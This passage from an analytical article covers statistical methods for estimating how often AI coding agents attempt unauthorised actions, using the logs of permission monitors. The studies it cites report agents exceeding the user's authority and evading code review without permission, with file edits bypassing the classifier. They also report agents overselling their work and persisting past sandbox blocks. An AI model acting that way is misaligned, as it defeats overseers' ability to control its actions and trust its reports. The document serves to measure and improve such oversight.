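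At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false alarm rate if the users were always right, but some of those denials were probably correct, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. At face value, a 0.9% false alarm rate would produce six or seven denials in 720 reviewed actions. OpenAI's snapshot contains seven, so it is equally compatible with no attempts and with a few.

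### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts to test auto mode. The prompts asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items might match, and whether the environment was development or production. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. A Claude model compared each action with the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

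The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authority, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 20%.

The monitor blocked 19.0% of attempts (*D*) and 19.8% of other actions (*F*), so a block gave no useful information about whether an action was an attempt. Attempts made up 56% of all actions and 55% of blocked ones. Rogan and Gladen required a test to detect disease better than chance, so the monitor would not meet their definition of a test.

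This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode approves without sending them to the classifier. When the agent could not find the command-line tool it expected, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items instead. This happened partly because the environment was simulated, though some real projects also control live systems through such files. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of attempts and wrongly blocked 32% of authorised actions.

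Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two rates come from different work. Their counts also show what happens when an analyst applies published error rates to a mix of tasks that those rates don't fit. The table below corrects each task's block rate using *F* = 0.4% and *D* = 83%.

| Task | Actions | Block rate | Estimated attempt rate | True attempt rate |
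|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart services | 44 | 32% | 38% | 9% |
| Cancel jobs | 89 | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Delete branches | 32 | 22% | 26% | 69% |
| Delete stored files | 88 | 8% | 9% | 95% |
| All tasks | 253 | 19% | 23% | 56% |

The estimates ranked the tasks in the reverse of their true order. Auto mode often blocked production restarts that the user had authorised, so the agent appeared to break the rules most often on a task where it mostly followed them. When the agent deleted stored files, it nearly always exceeded its authority, but mostly by editing files that the classifier never saw.

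Both error rates can change with the mix of actions, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common will typically detect a smaller share of cases, and raise fewer false alarms, where the disease is rare. Auto mode's false alarms follow that pattern, but its detection rate does the opposite. The monitor caught a far larger share of Anthropic's overeager actions than of the attempts in the stress test, which were much more common. This is probably because a disease is often more advanced, and easier to detect, where it is common, whereas Ji and colleagues made attempts common by making the boundary hard to see.

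The mix can change when the same agent moves to another environment. Auto mode blocked 11% of actions in prompts set in development environments and 29% in those set in production. The true attempt rate rose much less, from 51% to 62%. Most of the rise in blocks came from changes in the monitor's error rates. The share of authorised actions it wrongly blocked rose from 9% to 35%, and the share of attempts it caught rose from 12% to 25%.

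If error rates differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues advise estimating them separately for each group. For a log, this means applying the correction to each kind of task and adding up the results. The correction doesn't work for a task such as deleting stored files, where the monitor blocked a smaller share of attempts than of authorised actions, although the log had only four authorised actions for that task.

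### Grading a sample of blocks

People can avoid most of the trouble with *F* by grading a random sample of the blocks themselves. If a share *v* of the graded blocks are real attempts, then caught attempts make up *Bv* of all actions, and

*a* = *Bv* / *D*

In the example with a block rate of 0.6%, suppose graders examine 200 blocks and find 67 real attempts. The 95% interval for *v* is about 27% to 40%, so *a* lies between 0.20% and 0.29% if *D* is 83%. This range is narrower than the 0.07% to 0.37% obtained from Anthropic's 10,000 calls, though it requires only 200 judgements. The 200 blocks also come from this agent's work rather than that of Anthropic's employees.

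Grading the blocks sets a minimum for the attempt rate whatever the value of *D*. Since *D* cannot exceed 100%, the attempt rate must be at least *Bv*, about 0.2% in the example. Graders can't learn about misses from blocks, so setting a maximum still requires *D* or a separate search of the actions that the monitor allowed.

If attempts are as rare as one action in 10,000, a sample of 200 blocks would contain about four real attempts. The interval for *v* would be wide, roughly 0.8% to 5%, but it would exclude zero, which was not possible using the correction with *F*.

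At such low rates, the graders' own mistakes matter. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the 196 false alarms, they add about ten attempts to the four real ones, and the estimate is three and a half times the true value. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of alarms from vibrating industrial machinery, uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to account for human reviewers' mistakes. Its reviewers wrongly confirmed 58% of false alarms in a set of very hard cases. The study assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm 5% to 10% of false alarms in groups of clear cases and 15% to 30% in groups with many hard ones, and it corrects each group separately.

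Reviewers also overlook real problems. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations with the ordering agent, without seeing the automated judge's scores. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect. Companies that grade blocks could likewise hide the monitor's reason from graders at first, since a grader who reads "Data Exfiltration" before the command may defer to that label.

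### Changes to the monitor that look like changes in the model

An analyst who tracks the estimate over time needs to know the error rates of each version of the monitor, because an update can change the number of blocks even if the agent's behavior stays the same. In auto mode, for example, the full pipeline would block 0.6% of the actions of an agent with an attempt rate of 0.24%. The stricter first stage alone, which has a miss rate of 6.6% and a false alarm rate of 8.5%, would block 8.7% of them.

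An analyst would probably notice a change that large, but a small one can distort the estimate just as much. Suppose an update to the monitor raises the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.6% and leaves the miss rate unchanged. The block rate rises from 0.6% to 0.8%. An analyst who still uses the old *F* would calculate an attempt rate of 0.48% and wrongly conclude that the agent's attempt rate had doubled. An update that made the monitor more lenient would make the agent appear to have improved.

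Developers routinely update monitors in ways that change their error rates. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases in 2026, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If real attempts were like those attacks, the classifier would catch about 6% more attempts with no change in the agent. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the revised classifier, which would affect the block rate more than the miss rate would.

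The users can change too. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, which brought in people who had not chosen it. SWE-BENIGN reports that block rates in its source data differed by a factor of 1.81 between permission modes, even after adjustment for session length. People who choose different modes probably do different work, so a change of default could shift the block rate while the model and the monitor stay the same.

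A company can separate these effects if it stores the actions with the context the monitor read. It can then run the old and new versions of the monitor on the same actions, which is the kind of comparison SWE-BENIGN was built for. If the old version blocks 0.6% of them and the new version 0.8%, the difference comes from the monitor. To look for a change in the agent, the company can run one version of the monitor on actions from before and after the agent's update. Even then, a new model may phrase harmless commands in ways that trigger more false alarms, so graders need to examine a sample of blocks from both periods.

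## Finding the harmful actions that the monitor allowed

Measuring the detection rate *D* on an agent's own work requires searching the allowed actions for harmful ones, which are usually rare. In the earlier example of an agent with a block rate of 0.6%, about 41 of every 99,400 allowed actions were missed attempts.

### Verification bias

Doctors have the same difficulty when they evaluate a screening test for cancer. A biopsy would show whether a patient has cancer, but doctors mostly biopsy patients whose screening result was abnormal. Few of the patients whom the test missed have a biopsy, so the test seems to detect a larger share of cancers than it does. Epidemiologists call this verification bias.

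Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of the biopsies find cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those biopsies find cancer. Among patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if five in 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, there are probably about 50 cases among all 400. By the same reasoning, there are about 67 among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

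Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. Applied to a monitor, it is

*D* = *n*₁*p*₁ / (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂)

where *n*₁ is the number of blocked actions and *p*₁ is the share of checked blocks that were real attempts. For allowed actions, the corresponding figures are *n*₂ and *p*₂. Suppose a company has a log of 100,000 actions and checks some of each kind:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
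| Actions in the log | 600 | 99,400 |
| Actions checked | 200 | 3,000 |
| Attempts found | 67 | 1 |
| Estimated attempts in the log | 201 | 33 |

The monitor's corrected detection rate is 86% (201 of 234). The uncorrected rate is 99%, based on the monitor stopping 67 of the 68 attempts that graders found.

The correction assumes that the checked actions in each column are typical of that column. For medicine, Cronin and Vickers state the condition that only the test result may influence who gets the biopsy. A company violates this condition if it checks allowed actions only after a user complains. A large share of those checks would find misses, so applying that share to all 99,400 allowed actions would greatly exaggerate the total. Misses that nobody noticed would never enter the sample.

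### Random and score-weighted audits

A random sample of allowed actions meets the condition, but it finds very few misses. In the table above, each miss found represents 33 in the log. If the true detection rate is 83%, a sample of 3,000 would contain 1.2 misses on average. About 29% of the time, the company would find none and estimate a detection rate of 100%. About 36% of the time it would find one and estimate 86%, and about 22% of the time it would find two and estimate 75%.

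Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because none of the women who tested negative and had the follow-up examination had the disease. A single case among those women would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

A company can find more misses by checking more of the actions that the monitor rated as suspicious but still allowed. It then has to weight each miss by the inverse of its probability of being sampled. If graders check one in five suspicious actions and one in 60 of the rest, a miss counts as five if the action was rated suspicious and as 60 otherwise.

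We can estimate how much this would help from Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode's two stages. The strict first stage flags 93.4% of attempts and the full system stops 83%, so the second stage clears 10.4% of all attempts after the first has flagged them. In the log of 100,000 actions, about 25 of the 41 misses would be among the 8,100 actions that the second stage cleared. The other 16 would be among the 91,300 actions that the first stage didn't flag.

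If graders checked 1,500 actions from each group, they would find about five misses on average, four times as many as in a random sample of the same size. But the standard error of the estimated total would fall only from about 37 misses to 33. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where graders would usually find no misses and each miss found would add 61 to the estimate. The best split for estimating the total, about 800 flagged actions and 2,200 unflagged ones, would reduce the standard error only to 30. Score-weighted audits are therefore much more useful for collecting examples of misses than for estimating how many there are.

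Cronin and Vickers simulated a similar scheme with 5,000 patients, one in ten of whom had a biopsy. The chance of a biopsy rose from 0.6% for the lowest tenth of test scores to 34% for the highest. They measured how well the test ranked patients with the disease above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 patients who all had biopsies would have been about as precise.

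Either kind of audit should sample from all the agent's actions, including those that never reached the monitor. A sample of only the classifier's approvals would leave out file edits, which accounted for many of the misses in the stress test by Ji and colleagues. Claude Code's exported record contains no score, so a company that wanted a weighted audit would have to score the stored actions itself.

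### Audits that find nothing

Even if an audit finds no harmful actions, the monitor may have missed many. If a share *p* of allowed actions is harmful, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so at any higher rate the sample would contain at least one harmful action more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this 3/*n* rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications.

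If a sample of 3,000 allowed actions contains no harmful ones, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions among those allowed is 0.1%, or 1,000 per million. This can be higher than the rate at which a monitor blocks actions. The Codex reviewer, for example, denied seven in 10,000 actions, or 700 per million, including any false alarms. In the log of 100,000 actions, the monitor caught 201 attempts and could have missed up to 99 more under this limit, so its detection rate could be as low as 67%.

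Models A and B from the first section each had five missed attempts per million actions. To establish with 95% confidence that a model's rate was no higher than this, graders would have to check 600,000 allowed actions and find no harmful ones. Only an automated grader could realistically check that many.

The rule also assumes that graders recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only a share *g*, the limit rises to 3/(*ng*). The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If graders recognised only that share of harmful actions, the limit after 3,000 clean checks would be about 0.7%.

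Auditors would probably do better than the testers, who were in the middle of a coding task. But audits are also monotonous, and the testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. A company can estimate *g* by mixing known harmful actions into the sample without telling the graders which ones they are.

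### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two detectors that examine the same actions. If the first finds *n*₁ harmful actions, the second finds *n*₂, and both find *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is

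*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

The estimate includes actions that neither detector found. Epidemiologists use it to count cases of a disease that are missing from two registers.

Anthropic's experiment provides a good test of the formula, because the researchers inserted the dangerous commands and therefore knew the total:

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
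| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The formula gives 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 commands, but the true number was 1,053. Auto mode and the testers together caught 943, so the estimate implies that both missed 35 commands. They actually missed 110. The usual 95% interval, roughly 950 to 1,010, excludes the true total, and an analyst who didn't know that total would have had no sign that the estimate was wrong.

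*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for the method. The population must be clearly defined, the analyst must be able to match cases between the sources, the sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in each source. The experiment met the first two, but its sources were not independent. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of the rest. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

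Some commands were probably more obviously dangerous than others, to both people and the classifier, so the overlap was larger than chance would produce. This made the estimate too low, because the overlap is its denominator. Differences in how easy commands are to catch bias the estimate less if they affect only one detector. For example, testers became less attentive as sessions went on, but auto mode didn't, so this should not have biased the estimate.

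*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* describes the same pattern in disease surveillance, where older patients with milder whooping cough were expected to be less likely to be tested, test positive and appear in official reports. Similarly, a monitor and a second detector may both miss harmful actions that look ordinary. When the two detectors tend to notice the same things, the formula's result is therefore better treated as a minimum. A company that checks its monitor with a second language model should expect this overlap, particularly if the models are closely related.

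The conditional rates in the experiment depend on knowing that neither detector caught 110 of the commands, and nobody would know that count for a deployed agent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. With a third detector, an analyst can check, among the harmful actions it found, whether the first detector caught a larger share of those the second caught than of those the second missed. This helps only if the third detector does not miss the same actions as the other two.

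*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much the choice of sources matters. It applies the same formula to missing records rather than missed attempts. Theodoro reran agents' recorded sessions on a test system with two telemetry logs, which are streams of records that software sends out as it works. He cut off both streams at once for 15 to 45 seconds, then estimated the total number of actions from the records that survived.

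With the two telemetry logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, because the same interruption removed records from both logs. Theodoro then combined the telemetry with a record of what had changed in the environment by the end of the run. The new interval, which also accounted for variation between sessions, contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults, and counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300.

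The record of final changes worked well as a second detector because it missed different things from the first, such as changes that a later action had undone. For a monitor that reads commands, a useful second detector might likewise check which files, jobs and permissions actually changed.

Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss and found that the method can fail without warning. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval was barely wider than before but contained the true total only 19% of the time. Poor matching also caused failures. In infrastructure tasks, the success rate fell from 95% to 40% when records were matched by what the action did instead of by exact identifiers. An analyst who compares a monitor's blocks with a reviewer's findings therefore needs both to use the same identifier for each action.

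### Reviewing whole sessions

Even a perfect audit of single actions can miss harm that results from several actions together. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a test folder to reproduce a fault. Hours later, the user asks it to share the test folder with an outside contractor, and it does. Each action looks acceptable to a grader who sees it alone, but together they leak the records. A random sample of 3,000 from 99,400 actions would contain both only about once in 1,100 audits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the general point that each step "can look acceptable on its own" when the outcome of the sequence is not. It also describes a newer monitor that follows the whole session.

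Reviewers can look for such harm afterwards if they have complete transcripts. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 code repositories. It includes users' messages, agents' replies and tool calls, and for some sessions the agents' reasoning. All the developers opted in to public logging, so they are early adopters and may not be typical.

A group of researchers used a language model to check 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from their own work, for two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" is when the agent weakens or skips a review of its work without the user's permission. "Overselling" is when the agent tells the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

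The researchers wrote detailed instructions for the judge, Claude Opus 5, on each behaviour. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading the cases that the judge had marked as severe. For monitor evasion, the judge had to identify a check that applied to the work, find an action that weakened it and confirm that the user had not given informed permission. A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production, or if the misconduct was flagrant. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued for innocence in each severe case and decided whether to overturn the finding.

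This second check makes false accusations less likely, but GPT-5.6 Sol examined only sessions that the judge had already marked as severe, so it could not catch any that the judge had missed. The researchers also told the judge to resolve unknowns in the agent's favour when deciding severity, and they found it hard to detect misleading omissions. All of this tends to make the rates too low. The rates could also be too high, since the researchers give no error rates for the finished judge. If it still wrongly marked 1% of innocent sessions as severe, those mistakes would account for about half of the cases.

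Almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases came from a single user's sessions. That user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave agents more rules to break and the judge clearer evidence when they did. Many other sessions required no review, so they could not contain evasion. The 1.9% therefore depends on both how many users set up checks and how often agents evade them.

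These rates also can't simply be added to a monitor's block rate, because they count sessions rather than actions and cover much that an action monitor isn't designed to check. For example, a permission check wouldn't stop a false statement that all tests passed, because the statement isn't a tool call.

Anthropic has reviewed whole auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, on a separate scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. At a severity of 7 or more, which includes deleting rows from a production database, 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of sessions with manual approval.

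The 2.4% shows that serious harm gets past the monitor, but it is a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. This also weakens the comparison with manual approval. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if harm were equally common in both. Anthropic could estimate the overall rates by also grading a random sample of unflagged sessions and applying Begg and Greenes' correction to each mode.

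## Repeated attempts and sessions that end early

Ten attempts in one session are weaker evidence about a model than one attempt in each of ten sessions, because the ten in one session may all be tries at the same thing. Sessions also end at different points, and repeated blocks may themselves cause a session to end early. Treating every logged action as a separate trial ignores both problems.

### Retries in Boundary-Bench

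Some of the best data on retries come from Boundary-Bench, a benchmark that Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, such as building a program from its source code, three times each under three security policies. The loosest policy gave the agent administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to a fixed list of approved domains and made most of the disk read-only.

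The operating system enforced these limits with fixed rules, so the data contain none of the misjudgements a classifier can make. Nobody told the agents about the policy, and an agent that tried to reach an unapproved domain saw only an ordinary network error. Its blocked requests count as attempts because the policy forbade them, but they aren't evidence that the agent would knowingly break a rule.

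Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records (33%) had at least one blocked action. The trials contained 5,800 blocked actions, an average of 2.8 per trial. If these had been spread randomly across the trials, about 94% of trials would have had at least one.

| | Network | Privileges | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | 5,250 | 392 | 158 |
| Trials with at least one | 500 | 283 | 158 |
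| Blocked actions per such trial | 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Tasks with at least one | 55 | 60 | not given |

The network limit looks 13 times as important as the limit on privileges if you count actions, but less than twice as important if you count trials. Privilege limits affected slightly more tasks than the network limit did.

Davidovich and colleagues matched requests by destination and estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeat requests to a destination already blocked in the same trial. One trial had 86 repeat requests to a single destination. The model may not have chosen to make many of these requests, since package installers retry failed downloads by default and the log doesn't show which retries were deliberate. There were no repeats after errors that looked final, such as a refusal to write to a read-only disk.

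The share of trials with a block also depended heavily on the task. It was 14.4% on tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, 51.6% on tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution, and 67.8% on seven tasks that nobody could complete within the policy. Those seven tasks accounted for 9% of the trials but 32% of the blocks. The same 12 agents worked on all three groups, so a company could see a similar rise in blocks just by giving its agent tasks that its security policy makes impossible.

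### Actions, sessions and goals

Which count to use depends on the question. The number of attempts matters for evaluating the monitor, because each attempt is another one it could miss. The share of sessions with an attempt shows how widespread the behaviour is. The number of distinct goals comes closest to measuring what we want to know about the model, which is how often it sets out to do something forbidden, but goals are the hardest to count.

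*LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of rule-based guardrails for agents, reports both blocked calls and distinct denied actions. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When denials included an explanation, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. Across all five models, adding explanations to the denials reduced blocked calls by 27%, from 983 to 719. The study's recovery rates imply that distinct denied actions fell by only about 15%, from roughly 620 to 530.

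Agents do not always retry. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests tool-using agents in conversations with adversarial users. One of its monitors blocked 109 of 1,541 calls, and the published percentages imply that each block came from a different episode. *AgentLTL* (2026) checked whether agents repeated a call on the next turn after a warning. The highest rate for any type of rule was about 4%.

These studies used different models, tasks and refusal messages, so an analyst can't use a single retry rate from them to estimate the number of goals from the number of blocks. Persistence can also change between generations of models. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they hit a sandbox limit, but that a newer model trained for long tasks often kept trying.

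Matching repeated calls can miss further attempts at the same goal. For example, an agent that can't download a package from one site may try another. AgentLTL's measure would miss this, and it would also miss a retry several turns later. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, lists as an open question whether models retry a refused action by writing it differently. For now, someone has to read the transcript to decide which blocks involve the same goal.

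Retries also make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose the earlier log of 100,000 actions and 600 blocks covers 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each. If the blocks are independent, the 95% interval for the block rate is 0.55% to 0.65%. If they come in bursts of ten from 60 sessions, the log contains only 60 independent events, and the interval is three times as wide, from 0.45% to 0.75%.

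This weakens the earlier conclusion that collecting more of the log hardly helps. With independent blocks, the log contributed only 13% of the variance in the estimated attempt rate. With bursts of ten, it contributes 58%, provided that the calls used to measure the false alarm rate are themselves independent. More sessions would then improve the estimate considerably, though more actions from the same sessions might not.

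The usual remedy is to calculate a clustered interval by resampling whole sessions. A program draws 1,000 sessions at random from the log, allowing repeats, and calculates the block rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Where several sessions share a task, Bouke recommends grouping them by task and resampling the groups instead. That would matter a lot in Boundary-Bench, where five tasks produced 53% of the blocks.

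A large sample can contain very few independent observations. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued each of ten real coding sessions in nine ways and scored how realistic the results looked. Differences between the ten original sessions accounted for 92% of the variance, so the 90 scores held only as much information as about 11 independent ones. Lim and Neo therefore calculated their interval from ten session averages. The same calculation applies to any measure that varies mainly between sessions, although their score did not measure blocks.

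### Competing ways for a session to end

A session has a limited number of steps in which an incident can happen, and that number depends on what else might end it. Bouke describes this with a competing-hazards model, a tool that medical statisticians use when patients can die of several causes. A hazard is the probability that something happens at a given step, among sessions still running at that step. Each step has five possible results:

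- the agent completes the task, with probability *s*;
- the agent stops safely, for example by reporting that it can't continue, with probability *g*;
- the agent causes an incident, with probability *e*;
- the monitor terminates the session, with probability *d*;
- the session continues.

A blocked attempt falls under the last of these, because the agent carries on afterwards. As before, the incident hazard is

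*e* = *a* × *m*

The total hazard of ending is *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* + *d*. For an incident to happen at step *t*, the session must survive every earlier step. Adding up the steps gives the probability that a session of at most *K* steps ends in an incident:

*P*(*K*) = Σ *e*ₜ(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₜ₋₁), for *t* = 1 to *K*

If the hazards are the same at every step, this simplifies to

*P*(*K*) = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ]

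Suppose that on each step an agent has a 2% chance of making an attempt, a 2% chance of completing its task and a 1% chance of stopping safely. Sessions last at most 100 steps, and the monitor blocks actions but never ends a session. If the monitor misses 5% of attempts, *e* is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and *h* is 0.001 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.031. With no monitor, every attempt causes an incident, so *e* is 0.02 and *h* is 0.05.

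| Outcome within 100 steps | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 61.7% | 39.8% |
| Safe stop | 30.9% | 19.9% |
| Incident | 3.1% | 39.8% |
| Still running | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Average number of steps | 30.9 | 19.9 |

The monitor lets through one attempt in 20, but removing it makes incidents only 13 times as common, because an unmonitored session ends at its first attempt, while a monitored one usually continues and can include further attempts. Monitored sessions last 1.55 times as long on average, so they contain 1.55 times as many attempts, and 20 / 1.55 is about 13. In sessions of at most ten steps, removing the monitor would make incidents 18 times as common, because fewer sessions have time for a second attempt.

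Dividing the 3.1% by the miss rate gives an estimated latent failure rate of 62%, but the true rate is 40%. The error is larger for tasks that the agent can't complete. If *s* is zero and nothing else changes, 6.1% of monitored sessions end in an incident. Dividing by the miss rate then gives 122%, which is impossible, and the true rate is 63%.

Ignoring the other ways a session can end causes a different error. If every session ran until it caused an incident or reached step 100, the probability of an incident would be 1 − (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰, which is 9.5% with the monitor and 87% without it. Both figures are far too high because an agent stops making attempts once it has finished its task.

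### Evidence on stopping

In the model, safe stopping matters as much as the attempt rate, but there is less evidence on it. In Boundary-Bench, agents rarely stopped early when the policy obstructed them. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% under the loosest policy to 65.1% under the strictest. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, but early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

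Bouke interprets this as a safe-stopping hazard close to zero after a block. That may overstate the result, because Boundary-Bench classified failed runs by how long they took. An agent that worked for an hour and then honestly reported failure would probably be counted as having given a wrong solution. The tasks also had permitted solutions, so it was reasonable for a blocked agent to keep looking for one.

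Other studies suggest that persistence and rule-breaking go together. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared pairs of runs, one with instructions and reminders to keep working and one without. The median number of tool calls was 41 with them and 22 without. In 439 pairs, the agent broke a rule only in the run that pressed it to persist, and in half of these pairs it did so before any reminder arrived. Longer runs therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the instructions probably raised the attempt rate as well.

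An OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation shows a similar pattern for tasks that agents can't finish. Agents communicated through an improvised, unauthorised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were ones that no model had ever solved, though only 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks were unsolved. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The figures don't show whether agents broke the rules more often per step on unsolved tasks or just spent more steps on them.

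### Denial limits and informative censoring

Many sessions are what statisticians call censored, meaning they end before their outcome can be observed. If a company cuts off every session at 100 steps, the censoring doesn't bias estimates for the first 100 steps, because it doesn't depend on what the agent did. Censoring is informative when the sessions that are cut off had a different risk from those that continue, as happens when sessions are ended by a limit on repeated denials.

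| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 20 in the session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions instead | Codex aborts the turn |

Suppose 100 sessions would each contain 100 reviewed actions. In 90 of them, the monitor blocks 1% of actions. In the other ten, the agent keeps trying something forbidden and the monitor blocks half. Without a limit that ends sessions early, the log would contain 590 blocks in 10,000 actions, or 5.9%.

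Now suppose that three blocks in a row end a session. The ten troubled sessions last only 14 actions on average, so the log contains about 160 blocks in 9,140 actions, or 1.8%. The limit reduces the block rate by 70% even though the agent behaves as before.

The change over time is also misleading. The block rate falls from 5.9% at the first action to about 1% at the hundredth because almost all the troubled sessions have ended by then, not because agents learn from being blocked. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar result for the failure rates of agents on tasks of different lengths. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce a rate that seems to fall as a task goes on. Running the same task several times can help to distinguish this effect from a real fall within each task.

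Steps also depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites data in which a call that departed from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would too, after controlling for the model and the task.

An analyst can treat a halt as a separate outcome, the *d* in the model, rather than as ordinary censoring. The estimated incident rate is then correct for sessions with the limit in force, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the halted sessions without the limit. If ten of 100 sessions were halted, the incident rate without the limit could be up to ten percentage points higher, and the log alone can't narrow that range.

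In auto mode, the session usually continues after the limit, but the user now makes the decisions, so an analyst should not assume that the miss rate *m* in *a* × *m* stays the same. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%, though a user who has just seen three blocks in a row may look more carefully than those testers did. Approving the action returns the session to auto mode, so the miss rate can change several times in one session.

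Longer sessions are more likely to reach the limit of 20 through false alarms alone. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 5,000 harmless reviewed actions would produce 20 false alarms on average. Codex's limit is ten denials in 50 reviews, so false alarms do not add up over the whole session and would rarely trigger it on their own.

The rules can change as well. When Anthropic first described auto mode, a run with no user present ended when it reached the limit. Under the current rules, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A company comparing its logs from before and after this change could find longer sessions with more blocks, even if it used the same model throughout.

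Storage limits can also cut a log short. Boundary-Bench cut off transcripts that were too long, and its main analysis excludes them. When Davidovich and colleagues put them back, the shares of trials with a block rose slightly, to 15.2%, 54.9% and 69.8% for the three groups of tasks. Cutting off a transcript can only lower the number of blocks counted, so the excluded trials must have had blocks more often than the rest.

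### Reading the hazards from a log

To estimate the hazards, an analyst needs a step-by-step record like the one Bouke proposes, which gives each kind of ending its own code. The definition of a step must stay the same. At each step, the analyst divides the number of sessions that ended in a given way by the number still running when the step began.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a regression to estimate how the chance of an event depends on the step number and the experimental conditions. Each step of each session is a row of data. The study had only one type of event, an agent claiming a reward, so a monitor's log would need a version of the regression that handles several outcomes.

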